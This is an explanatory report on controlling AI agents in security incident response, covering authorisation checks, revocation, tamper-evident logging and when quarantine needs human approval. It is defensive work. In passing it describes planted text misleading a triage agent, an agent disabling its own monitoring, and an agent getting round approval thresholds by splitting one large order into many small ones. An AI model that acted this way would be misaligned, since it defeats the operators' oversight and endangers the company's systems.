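At 14:05 the isolation sub-agent asks to isolate W-17 for 30 minutes. Muruaga's software applies six conditions and refuses the request if any of them fails. One condition covers scope, history and budget, which the table lists separately:

| Check | What the software confirms | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender is the isolation sub-agent, acting for the triage agent and the security manager | A working identity system |
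| Scope | The sub-agent's permissions cover isolating W-17 | Proof, for a fixed policy |
| History | The action doesn't complete a forbidden combination | Proof, if the list of combinations is complete |
| Budget | W-17's rating of 0.02 fits the remaining budget | An accurate running total |
| Link to this task | The request belongs to incident 4471 and isn't a copy from an earlier case | Proof, for a fixed policy |
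| Approval | The action needs no approval, or has a valid one | Good configuration |
| Evidence | The log store is available to record the action | A working log store |
| Purpose | The task declared in advance includes isolating W-17 | Good configuration |

An approval is a single-use token tied to the session and to a hash of the exact action, target and parameters. If an analyst approves isolating W-17 and the sub-agent then changes the target to L-1, the hash no longer matches and the software refuses the action. In Muruaga's tests, it also refused expired and reused tokens.

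"Proof" in the table means a correct program will apply the policy as written, even if the policy is bad. Muruaga puts the link to the task among the checks with proof, although the paper's two theorems concern blast radius and forbidden combinations. The approval and purpose checks are weaker because they depend on how well the company set them up. A declared purpose of "contain the threat", for example, would fit almost any isolation. Muruaga reports that the attacks that still succeeded were concentrated in these two checks.

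The checks do not determine whether isolating W-17 is a good idea. If planted text has led the company's software to declare L-1 as the target, a request to isolate L-1 can pass all of them.

The checks are fast. On Muruaga's idle laptop, which handled one request at a time, the median check took 0.05 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 0.24 milliseconds. These figures exclude the model's running time, network delays, fetching the policy from another server and writing to the log store. The last omission matters because the software blocks any action when the log store is unavailable. When other programs were running on the laptop, the 99th percentile rose to between 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds, and reached 0.66 in individual repetitions. Network trips could easily take longer than the checks, but the total would probably still be small compared with the 26 seconds that isolation took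 in Microsoft's QNET case.

### Stopping work that a compromised agent has started

Suppose the company discovers at 14:12 that an attacker controls the triage agent. W-17 is already offline, and the isolation sub-agent has a token that works until 14:35. The triage agent's order to isolate a second workstation, W-23, is waiting in the endpoint service's queue.

OpenAI advises companies to stop issuing credentials to a compromised agent, end its tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to the services it uses. They should then verify that they have contained its earlier access and any work it delegated.

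That verification is difficult. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why three apparent successes don't settle the matter:

- The company can cancel the task, but MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour.
- It can revoke the triage agent's token, but a token made from it may still work.
- It can end the triage agent's program, but the order for W-23 is no longer in that program.

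All three steps can succeed, and W-23 can still go offline a minute later.

Zhu and Wang would add a *fence*, which blocks actions at each service that carries them out. The company first retires the grant that gave the triage agent its authority, so that nobody can issue new tokens under it. Each service then refuses further actions that depend on the retired grant and reports which ones it accepted before its fence was in place. A coordinator also compares the messages sent between services with those received, because an order in transit might not appear in either service's report.

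The procedure has three possible results: the old authority can no longer cause new actions, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. If a service doesn't reply, the third result applies, however long the company waits.

In a small test without outside services, a late order still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the grant without a fence. Retiring the grant and using a fence together blocked the order in two runs. The fence also worked after a restart and against an outdated process. These few runs show that retiring the grant isn't enough without a fence. A company can use this method only if its products support fences. If an endpoint service offers no way to query or block old orders, the result would be uncertain.

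Withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. W-17 stays offline until someone sends a release order, and the sub-agent can't send one if the company has revoked its token. Letting the sub-agent keep permission to release machines is also risky, because an intruder on W-17 would want the machine back online. The safest course is probably to hand every open quarantine to an analyst, who can decide using evidence that didn't pass through the triage agent.

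The state of W-23 may be unclear if the endpoint service hasn't replied. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a grant prevents a second attempt but doesn't establish whether the first succeeded. An analyst can look up W-23's current state and reverse the isolation, but if the reporting agent had already sent a memory image to an outsider, revocation couldn't bring it back.

### Choosing which agents lose access

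Short expiry is the simplest way to withdraw authority, because the company only has to refuse the next renewal. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. At 14:12, the sub-agent's 30-minute token would work for another 23 minutes, whereas a five-minute token would expire within five. But the sub-agent would need five renewals during W-17's quarantine. Each renewal would add a delay, and the response would stop if the issuer were unavailable.

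The company could also revoke a whole branch of the delegation chain, meaning the triage agent and every agent below it. Services then have to check whether a token is still valid, and the delay depends on how deep the chain is. If a service checks tokens entirely offline, revoking them before they expire is extremely hard or impossible.

Revoking the branch can remove too much. Suppose the evidence sub-agent also collects records for a compliance agent, under a separate grant from the security manager. Cutting off everything below the triage agent would stop that work as well. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its access as long as one independent valid path connects it to a trusted starting point. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the delegation being withdrawn, the agents that lose access are

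T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that valid delegations connect to a trusted starting point, and the minus sign removes any agents still connected afterwards. The evidence sub-agent is still connected through the compliance agent, so it keeps its access.

During an attack, the company may need to withdraw several delegations at once. Liu and colleagues calculate the result for all withdrawn delegations together, because checking each one separately can miss agents that should be removed. Suppose the company withdraws both delegations to the evidence sub-agent. The sub-agent now has no path and should be removed, but a program that checks each delegation separately finds that the other still provides a path, so it removes nobody. In randomly generated networks, checking delegations separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

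The test of VERA used 25 combinations of agent workflow and input, ran each 20 times and replayed the delegations. In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent had another valid path. VERA always preserved that agent's access, while revoking the branch always removed it. A third method, which looked only at agents run by the same organisation, missed some agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. These results follow largely from the definitions, so they confirm that the software applies the rule correctly but don't show that the rule suits every emergency.

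In a network of 2,000 agents, checking the evidence for a withdrawal took about 0.46 seconds. A service does this once per withdrawal, not for every action. However, VERA doesn't include a way to notify services of withdrawals, and a service that hasn't been notified will continue to accept the withdrawn authority.

The rule may also preserve too much access after a compromise. The evidence sub-agent's second grant is valid, but the sub-agent may have read planted instructions in the triage agent's messages. Zhu and Wang would let the sub-agent continue only after software has explicitly moved its work to the second grant. The move prevents it from using the triage agent's old authority for compliance work, but doesn't remove the planted text from its memory.

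### Authority granted and authority usable now

A warning about an agent can limit what that agent may do without cancelling its token. Ibrahim and Li's delegation contracts already allow this, because software checks the contracts' terms at every request. The *Agent-ZTA* design (Khan and Syed, 2026) adds rules for how a warning about one agent affects others in the same chain. "ZTA" stands for zero trust architecture, in which being inside the company's network isn't enough to gain access.

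Agent-ZTA distinguishes the authority an agent has received, *D*, from the part it may use now, *E*. The basic rule is

E ⊆ D

which means that every action in *E* must also be in *D*. A warning can make *E* smaller while the agent's token stays the same. A later all-clear can restore some or all of the lost permissions but never add to *D*.

An outside monitor issues warnings, which can pass up or down the delegation chain. If the monitor reports that the triage agent is compromised, the warning passes down and can restrict the isolation sub-agent. If the isolation sub-agent reads planted text, the warning passes up, and the software reassesses only the triage agent's work on that incident, so responses to unrelated incidents can continue. That reassessment could be too narrow if the triage agent uses the same memory for all incidents.

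The company's policy decides which actions each warning affects. Suppose the triage agent's condition matters for isolating machines but not for reading records:

| Situation | What the isolation sub-agent may do |
|---|---|
| No warnings | Read W-17's records and isolate W-17 |
| Triage agent reported as compromised | Read the records only |
| Triage agent's status missing or out of date | Read the records only |
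| Isolation sub-agent reported to have read planted text | Read approved diagnostic material only |
| Warning about an agent outside this chain | No change |

The fourth row shows *jail mode*, in which policy blocks sensitive actions and may also forbid new delegation. It restricts only the requests that pass through the enforcement point, so confining the agent's program itself requires a separate sandbox.

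Khan and Syed haven't yet tested Agent-ZTA. They work through examples like those in the table and show from the rules that *E* can't exceed *D*. They suggest a future experiment comparing Agent-ZTA with a system that checks only the agent making the request. The experimenters would give both systems the same permissions and tools, and vary the source and timing of warnings. They would record which actions each system blocked, whether unrelated work continued and how long decisions took.

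The design also relies on the monitor, which may have no unusual action to detect if planted text only leads the triage agent to dismiss alerts. An attacker who can trigger a false warning about the triage agent could also halt a legitimate response.

### The October 2026 practices for rogue agents

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations whose agents act outside their instructions. The three US agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They use "SI", short for super intelligence, where most writers use "AI".

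The practices concern *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for example through prompt injection. It is a control incident if the triage agent disables its own monitoring to help it finish a task, but the agencies wouldn't treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident if planted text led to it. The company may not know why the agent acted until it investigates, so its first steps have to work in either case.

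Much of the preparation repeats established security advice, such as least privilege. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend several measures that bear directly on a triage agent:

- Limit communication between agents to the intended channels.
- Send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible.
- Write down the intended response to each defined scenario, and build software to enforce it automatically.
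- Build a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.
- Run drills for detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies also want agents to receive clear instructions about their task and its limits, but as one of ten technical measures.

Detection, response, recovery and reporting follow preparation. To detect problems, organisations monitor for unexpected activity and secure the monitors. They respond by collecting evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity, then verify and strengthen containment before letting any agent resume. Reporting includes contacting affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

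At 14:12, the company could follow this sequence by blocking the triage agent's access at the gateway and saving its messages before ending its program. Ending the program first might erase the text that misled the agent. Before restarting the agent, staff should try its old tokens and confirm that every service refuses them.

This advice is still separate from Nelson and colleagues' general guide to incident response. NIST's bulletin of 2 November 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists updating that guide as future work, along with monitoring and evidence collection for AI incidents.

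### Records that show who authorised an action

If W-23 does go offline, the endpoint service's log may name only the isolation sub-agent. OpenAI wants audit evidence to connect the person or system that started the work with the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. Muruaga's records include the acting agent, its scope, the action's parameters, the policy version and the decision. A record that combines these for W-17 might look like this:

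| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Authority | Security manager, then triage agent, then isolation sub-agent |
| Task | Incident 4471, task 1 |
| Request | Isolate W-17 for 30 minutes, received at 14:05 |
| Scope | Isolate and release W-17, until 14:35 |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 12, no approval required |
| Effect | Endpoint service lists W-17 as isolated at 14:06 |

Muruaga's software commits a record of each permitted action before the action runs, so none goes unrecorded. That record can't show whether the action succeeded, so the endpoint service has to report the result afterwards. The company should also log refusals, because ten refused attempts to isolate L-1 could be the first sign that someone has misled the sub-agent.

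The enforcement point should write this log because it receives the actual request and can record what the agent tried to do. Agents must not write the log, since a model's description of its own actions may be mistaken and a compromised agent could invent or omit entries. The enforcement point should write to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

A *hash chain* makes many changes to the log detectable. Each record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the record before it. Suppose four records cover the isolation of W-17, W-23, L-1 and W-31, in that order. If an intruder changes L-1 to W-18 in the third record, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. Removing the third record also causes a mismatch.

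However, if the intruder deletes the last two records, the first two still match and the isolation of L-1 disappears from the log. Muruaga acknowledges this weakness and recommends regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere independent and using a store that prevents deletion. If the company published the hash every minute, an intruder could remove at most the last minute of records unnoticed. The published copy would also expose an intruder who rewrote an old record and recalculated all the hashes after it.

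Liu and colleagues protect VERA's log of withdrawals with signed checkpoints that include the number of entries. Anyone who has seen a checkpoint can reject a later log with fewer entries. Neither method can detect a record that was false from the start or an action that bypassed the enforcement point.

### When the checking service is down

If the enforcement point can't complete its checks, it can refuse the request (*failing closed*) or allow it (*failing open*). Muruaga's software refuses any action, even an otherwise valid one, when the log store is unreachable. Agent-ZTA refuses by default when a required status report is missing or out of date, and Khan and Syed acknowledge that this can make the system less available.

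In cyber defence, refusing an action can be dangerous. An intruder who takes the log store offline at 14:04 prevents the agents from isolating W-17. If the store fails at 14:20 instead, the agents can't release W-17 at 14:35. Muruaga's tests included failures partway through a session. The software refused actions as intended, but the tests didn't measure the damage an intruder could do in the meantime.

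Failing open would be worse for an agent with broad permissions. An attacker who disabled the checking service could let a misled isolation sub-agent cut off any of the company's 1,260 machines.

Muruaga's design makes one exception to failing closed. If nobody has supplied a declared purpose, the software skips that check and relies on the others. At the invented company, the declared purpose limits the sub-agent to W-17. Without that limit, the sub-agent's role would allow it to isolate every machine, so the company should refuse any request that lacks a declared purpose.

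Backup copies of the checking service and log store would make an outage less likely. The company could also use tokens that the endpoint service can verify offline. These keep working when the issuer is down but are hard to withdraw early, so a reasonable compromise is to use them only for a small emergency permission, such as isolating one ordinary workstation for 30 minutes. For anything larger, analysts need their own accounts on the endpoint service, so that they can isolate or release a machine while the agents' gateway is down.

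## Which quarantine actions run without human approval

An intruder may reach a second machine while the isolation sub-agent waits for a person to approve isolating W-17. But if the sub-agent can act alone, a false alert may cut off a machine that people need. Wrongly isolating an ordinary workstation delays somebody by half an hour, but doing the same to the login server L-1 could stop work across the company.

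Whether to wait depends on how likely the alert is to be right and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability of a real intrusion, *C* the cost of a wrong quarantine, and *H* the extra harm an intruder does while the agents wait for an answer. If the person approving would always decide correctly, acting at once is cheaper on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). Suppose a wrong isolation of W-17 costs $50 in lost work, and waiting would let an intruder do $5,000 of extra damage. Acting at once then makes sense if the chance of a real intrusion is above about 1%, so even a weak alert is enough. For L-1, suppose a wrong isolation costs $100,000 and waiting costs $50,000. The chance then has to exceed 67%. These amounts are invented, and *H* is hard to estimate in practice, but the example shows why a single approval rule for every machine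 would work badly.

### How fast attackers move

Otto (2026) reports in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that on 30 November the FBI launched a 90-day campaign about containing fast intrusions without interrupting essential services. The campaign's first guide, *Countershift 01*, gives four speed figures, all taken from other publications.

In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, which is the figure most relevant to W-17. The FBI attributes it to one firm's reporting, and it matches a figure from CrowdStrike (2026). According to CrowdStrike, intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest intruder in 2025 took 27 seconds.

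A second firm found that the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 reached data theft in 72 minutes, so most took longer. The same figure appears in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents. According to the guide, this firm also found that attackers begin scanning for a new vulnerability 15 minutes after it is announced.

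The last figure, under three hours, is the time from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access. It comes from reporting cited in the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to automate break-ins. The notice applies the figure only to "some intrusions", and Otto points out that the campaign announcement gave no indication of how common they were.

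CrowdStrike sells automated protection, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products and urges customers to contain threats "at machine speed". Both benefit if companies think people are too slow. Their figures also come from attacks they observed or investigated, which may be worse than the typical alert at the invented company.

An intruder moving at the average speed still leaves time for human approval if an analyst is on duty. If the intruder entered W-17 at 14:02, they would reach another machine at 14:31, and an analyst at a desk could review the alert and approve the isolation well before then. At 03:00, an on-call analyst who needs 40 minutes to wake up, log in and read the case would be too late. Automation might also fail against the fastest intruder, since Microsoft's automatic isolation at QNET took 128 seconds from first detection.

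### What the FBI and CISA advise

The FBI's main advice is to settle approvals before an attack. For each essential service, an organisation should decide which protections run automatically, which actions the on-call responder may take without asking, and which decisions stay with the person who has authority over the service. The responder might be allowed to disable an account or restrict a remote connection. The person with authority over the service decides on anything that could interrupt it, and writes down in advance the conditions for taking it offline, which might include confirmed attacker control, data theft in progress or a risk to safety.

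Because an automatic action can interrupt legitimate work, the FBI recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections on systems the organisation has tested. It suggests choosing one service and two existing protections, then repeating an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, after each test. A test succeeds only if the protection takes effect and notifies someone, and the person named to reverse it can do so. The last condition is easy to neglect. For example, an analyst at the invented company might have permission to isolate W-17 but not to release it.

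CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, recommends designating authorised users to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. This would save time without letting software act alone. CISA also observes that tools like ARTEX change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques used. A procedure that already works for isolating a workstation may therefore only need a faster decision.

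The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) advises organisations to configure core containment actions, including isolating systems and revoking stolen credentials, to run automatically, with security staff reviewing them afterwards. But in the same notice, the FBI also says that an internal AI tool that reads untrusted outside material must be unable to change system settings "without human validation". That restriction may cover a triage agent that isolates machines, because the agent routinely reads attackers' text and isolating a machine arguably changes a system setting.

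The company can follow both recommendations if ordinary software, rather than a language model, triggers the automatic action. The software could isolate W-17 when a sensor reports contact with a known malicious server, while the triage agent investigates. A person would have to approve any isolation the triage agent proposed because of something it had read in a log. The company would lose some of the flexibility that justified using an agent, but only for the first few minutes.

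The trigger still needs care because harmless traffic can set it off. The FBI lists more than a hundred internet addresses connected with recent attacks, but advises organisations to check them before blocking any, because a cloud provider may since have given an address to a harmless customer. An employee who visits that customer's website could cause the alert about W-17. Half an hour offline is acceptable if that happens, but a permanent block on the address could cut the whole company off from a supplier.

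### Writing down standing authority

*Standing authority* is permission given in advance to take a defined action without asking again. For W-17, the security manager might write:

> When a sensor reports that an ordinary workstation has contacted a known malicious server, the isolation sub-agent may isolate that workstation for up to 30 minutes. The analyst on duty may release it at any time. The sub-agent's permission ends on 1 March 2027 unless the security manager renews it.

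The grant specifies an action, a target, a trigger, a time limit, a person who can reverse the action and a review date. Leaving out any of these makes the grant much broader. Without the trigger, the sub-agent could isolate a workstation because of instructions in a planted note. Without the review date, the permission would still apply after the company replaced the model or moved its payment system onto ordinary workstations.

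Some quarantines should not end automatically. The FBI advises deciding which protections can lapse and which should stay until someone confirms that the risk has passed. If the evidence sub-agent finds an intruder's program on W-17, a second grant could keep the machine offline until an analyst releases it.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes recording decisions about what AI agents may do without human approval in one table, with a row for each security workflow in which an agent could make a damaging or hard-to-reverse mistake. Without such a record, a team has to work out what its agents may do from tool settings and people's memories. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security under strict policy, while 39% described informal use with no policy.

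In a summary published by SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser describes five levels of autonomy:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI performs the action after a person approves it.
- Conditional: the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

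The largest step is from Supervised to Conditional, because that is where actions begin to run without individual approval.

Zeltser sets the level separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. This works well for an agent that removes phishing emails, which could read every mailbox freely but need approval to delete a message. It is too coarse for quarantine. Isolating W-17 and isolating L-1 would presumably both count as writing, so the company needs separate rows for different targets. Its entries, shown here as columns to fit the page, might be:

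| Decision | Isolate an ordinary workstation, such as W-17 | Disable an ordinary user account | Isolate a login server, such as L-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Conditional, for one machine and 30 minutes | Conditional if the user reports a login prompt they didn't start, otherwise Supervised | Supervised |
| Accountable person | Security manager | Security manager | Head of IT |
| Gate | The analyst on duty can release the machine | The analyst on duty can restore the account, and approves the supervised cases | The head of IT or a named deputy approves |
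| Residual risk | An employee loses half an hour; the time limit contains the harm | An employee can't do urgent work; the help desk can reach the analyst by phone | An intruder keeps access during the wait; interim restrictions reduce the harm |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrong isolations in a quarter, a new model, or 1 March 2027 | One wrong lockout of a manager on call, a new model, or 1 March 2027 | Any change to the login system, a new model, or 1 January 2027 |

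The account column depends on whether disabling an account also ends its open sessions, which only a test can settle. The FBI warns that blocking new logins may leave an intruder's existing session open, so the sub-agent might report success while the intruder continues to work. The FBI suggests opening a session with a practice account, disabling the account and checking that the session ends. The company should run this test before giving the action Conditional autonomy, because an automatic lockout that leaves the intruder connected disrupts the account's user with little benefit.

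Under Zeltser's approach, an agent gains autonomy through a good record and can lose it again. But a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent has isolated 50 workstations without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Those 50 cases may also have contained no planted text. The company should record the total number of isolations each quarter as well as the mistakes, because two mistakes in 10 isolations is a much higher error rate than two in 1,000.

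### A score for deciding which actions wait

Instead of writing a row for every case, the company could have software score each action. Muruaga defines an impact score as

I(a) = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × sensitivity

where each factor for action *a* lies between 0 and 1 and the *w*s are weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, a person must approve that exact action. The blast radius here belongs to the action itself, and is separate from the rating of each machine that counts towards the delegation budget.

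With invented weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the scores might be:

| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Sensitivity | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one workstation | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Proceeds |
| Isolate a login server | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.68 | Waits |
| Isolate all 1,200 workstations in one order | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | Proceeds |

For the login server, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.68. The first two results are sensible, but the third is alarming because the order would disconnect every workstation in the company. It still runs without approval because isolation is easy to reverse and involves little sensitive data. In a weighted sum, low values for some factors can offset a very high value for another. A separate rule, such as requiring approval for any blast radius above 0.5, would prevent this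 order from running automatically.

Zeltser's rule in the SANS summary compares an action's blast radius with how quickly it can be reversed. An agent may act without approval only if someone can undo the action before the damage spreads. Disconnecting 1,200 workstations fails that test even if each can be reconnected at the press of a button, because work stops immediately. The rule also gives companies a reason to make actions more reversible. For example, an agent would be able to remove suspected phishing emails without approval if it moved them to a recoverable folder.

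Neither method accounts for the harm an intruder could do while an action waits for approval. An intruder who controls L-1 may be able to log in as anyone in the company, so a delay there could do far more harm than a delay at W-17. Under the score, a person decides whether to isolate L-1 because isolating it is disruptive, but the score doesn't show how urgent that decision is. The approval request should therefore include the evidence of an intrusion and an estimate of what the intruder could reach next.

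### Many small actions

Suppose the company corrects the third score by raising irreversibility to 0.3, since staff would need hours to check and reconnect so many machines. The total becomes 0.56, and the order now needs human approval. But the isolation sub-agent can still isolate the same machines without approval by issuing 1,200 orders for one workstation each, because each order scores only 0.10.

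The sub-agent doesn't have to be malicious to split a large job into small orders, because its template handles one workstation at a time. Muruaga therefore treats approval for single actions and the cumulative budget as complementary. The company's budget would stop the sub-agent after fifteen workstations.

A faulty antivirus update from McAfee, a security software company, did comparable damage on 21 April 2010. The update misidentified a legitimate Windows file, svchost.exe, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus software quarantined or deleted the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but many of the damaged machines couldn't download a repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

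Quarantining one file on one computer is about the narrowest automatic action possible, and it is normally easy to reverse. In this case, however, the same error occurred on many machines at once and disabled the connection needed to correct it. No AI agent was involved, but a triage agent could also repeat a mistake across many machines if a bad detection rule flagged a harmless program on every workstation. A cap on isolations per hour would limit the damage. The company should also test the release command on an isolated machine, because a test on a connected one doesn't show whether the command works during isolation.

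### How well people review alerts and actions

Approval helps only if the person notices mistakes, and many security teams already have more work than they can handle. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams couldn't keep pace. Many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. At one minute each, 3,000 alerts would take one analyst 50 hours, or more than six working days. Approvals would take less time, because most alerts don't lead to a quarantine, but the same analysts would have to provide them.

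People who do look at a request may still wrongly approve it. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers often did so when they saw only a short description of the agent's next action. The experiment concerned data-sharing rather than quarantine, and the volunteers weren't necessarily security analysts, but an approval message that reads "Isolate L-1?" gives an analyst no more information than the volunteers had.

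A randomised controlled trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent had better results. Analysts who worked with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent helped partly by sorting the queue and explaining its verdicts. Analysts who used it spent 53% more time on malicious emails and didn't automatically accept its verdict when it called an email malicious.

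That is encouraging for quarantine, which the agent usually requests because it has judged something malicious. It is less reassuring about threats the agent wrongly dismisses. If the triage agent labels W-17's alert harmless, there may be no action to approve and no reason for an analyst to open the case. The company would also have to send analysts a sample of dismissed alerts, ideally mixed with test cases whose answers it knows. It could then measure how often its staff accept a wrong verdict.

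### The case for and against approving each action

The best reason to require approval for each action is that a person can use information the agents lack. An analyst may know that the finance team is about to send payments from W-17, or may phone the user and learn that the suspicious program is a new accounting tool. A person can also refuse a quarantine triggered by planted text, if the approval screen shows the original alert and the machine's inventory record as well as the triage agent's summary.

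Approval also makes someone accountable for the decision, though this can be mostly a formality when an analyst has forty requests waiting and ten seconds for each. Zeltser's matrix assigns an accountable person to every workflow, even if the agent acts alone, so a company can have accountability without a person approving each action.

The case against requiring human approval relies on attack speed and analysts' limited time. The vendors' figures may exaggerate the typical danger, but the FBI and CISA, which don't sell security products, both want organisations to settle containment decisions beforehand. Wrongly isolating one workstation also does so little harm that reviewing each request may take more time than it saves. If a review takes five minutes and one isolation in twenty is wrong, analysts spend 100 minutes to save one employee 30.

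Requiring approval for each action is hard to justify for W-17, provided that the trigger is independent of the language model and the total number of isolations is limited. For L-1, approval is usually worth the delay. The user account is harder to decide because locking out the wrong person for half an hour may be trivial on an ordinary afternoon but serious if that person is responding to the same attack.

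The company still needs a plan for an intruder who takes over L-1 at 03:00, when the head of IT doesn't answer. The FBI recommends naming an alternate and practising how to decide without the usual approver. It also says a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems, and similar reasoning could apply here. The company might give the agents standing authority to limit L-1 to known users on its own network while they try to reach an approver.

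If the deputy doesn't answer either, the company could let the isolation go ahead after ten minutes, but only if L-2 is working. An attacker who knew this rule might get L-1 disconnected by triggering a false alert and flooding both phones with calls. The company would then have no spare login server, but staff could still log in through L-2.
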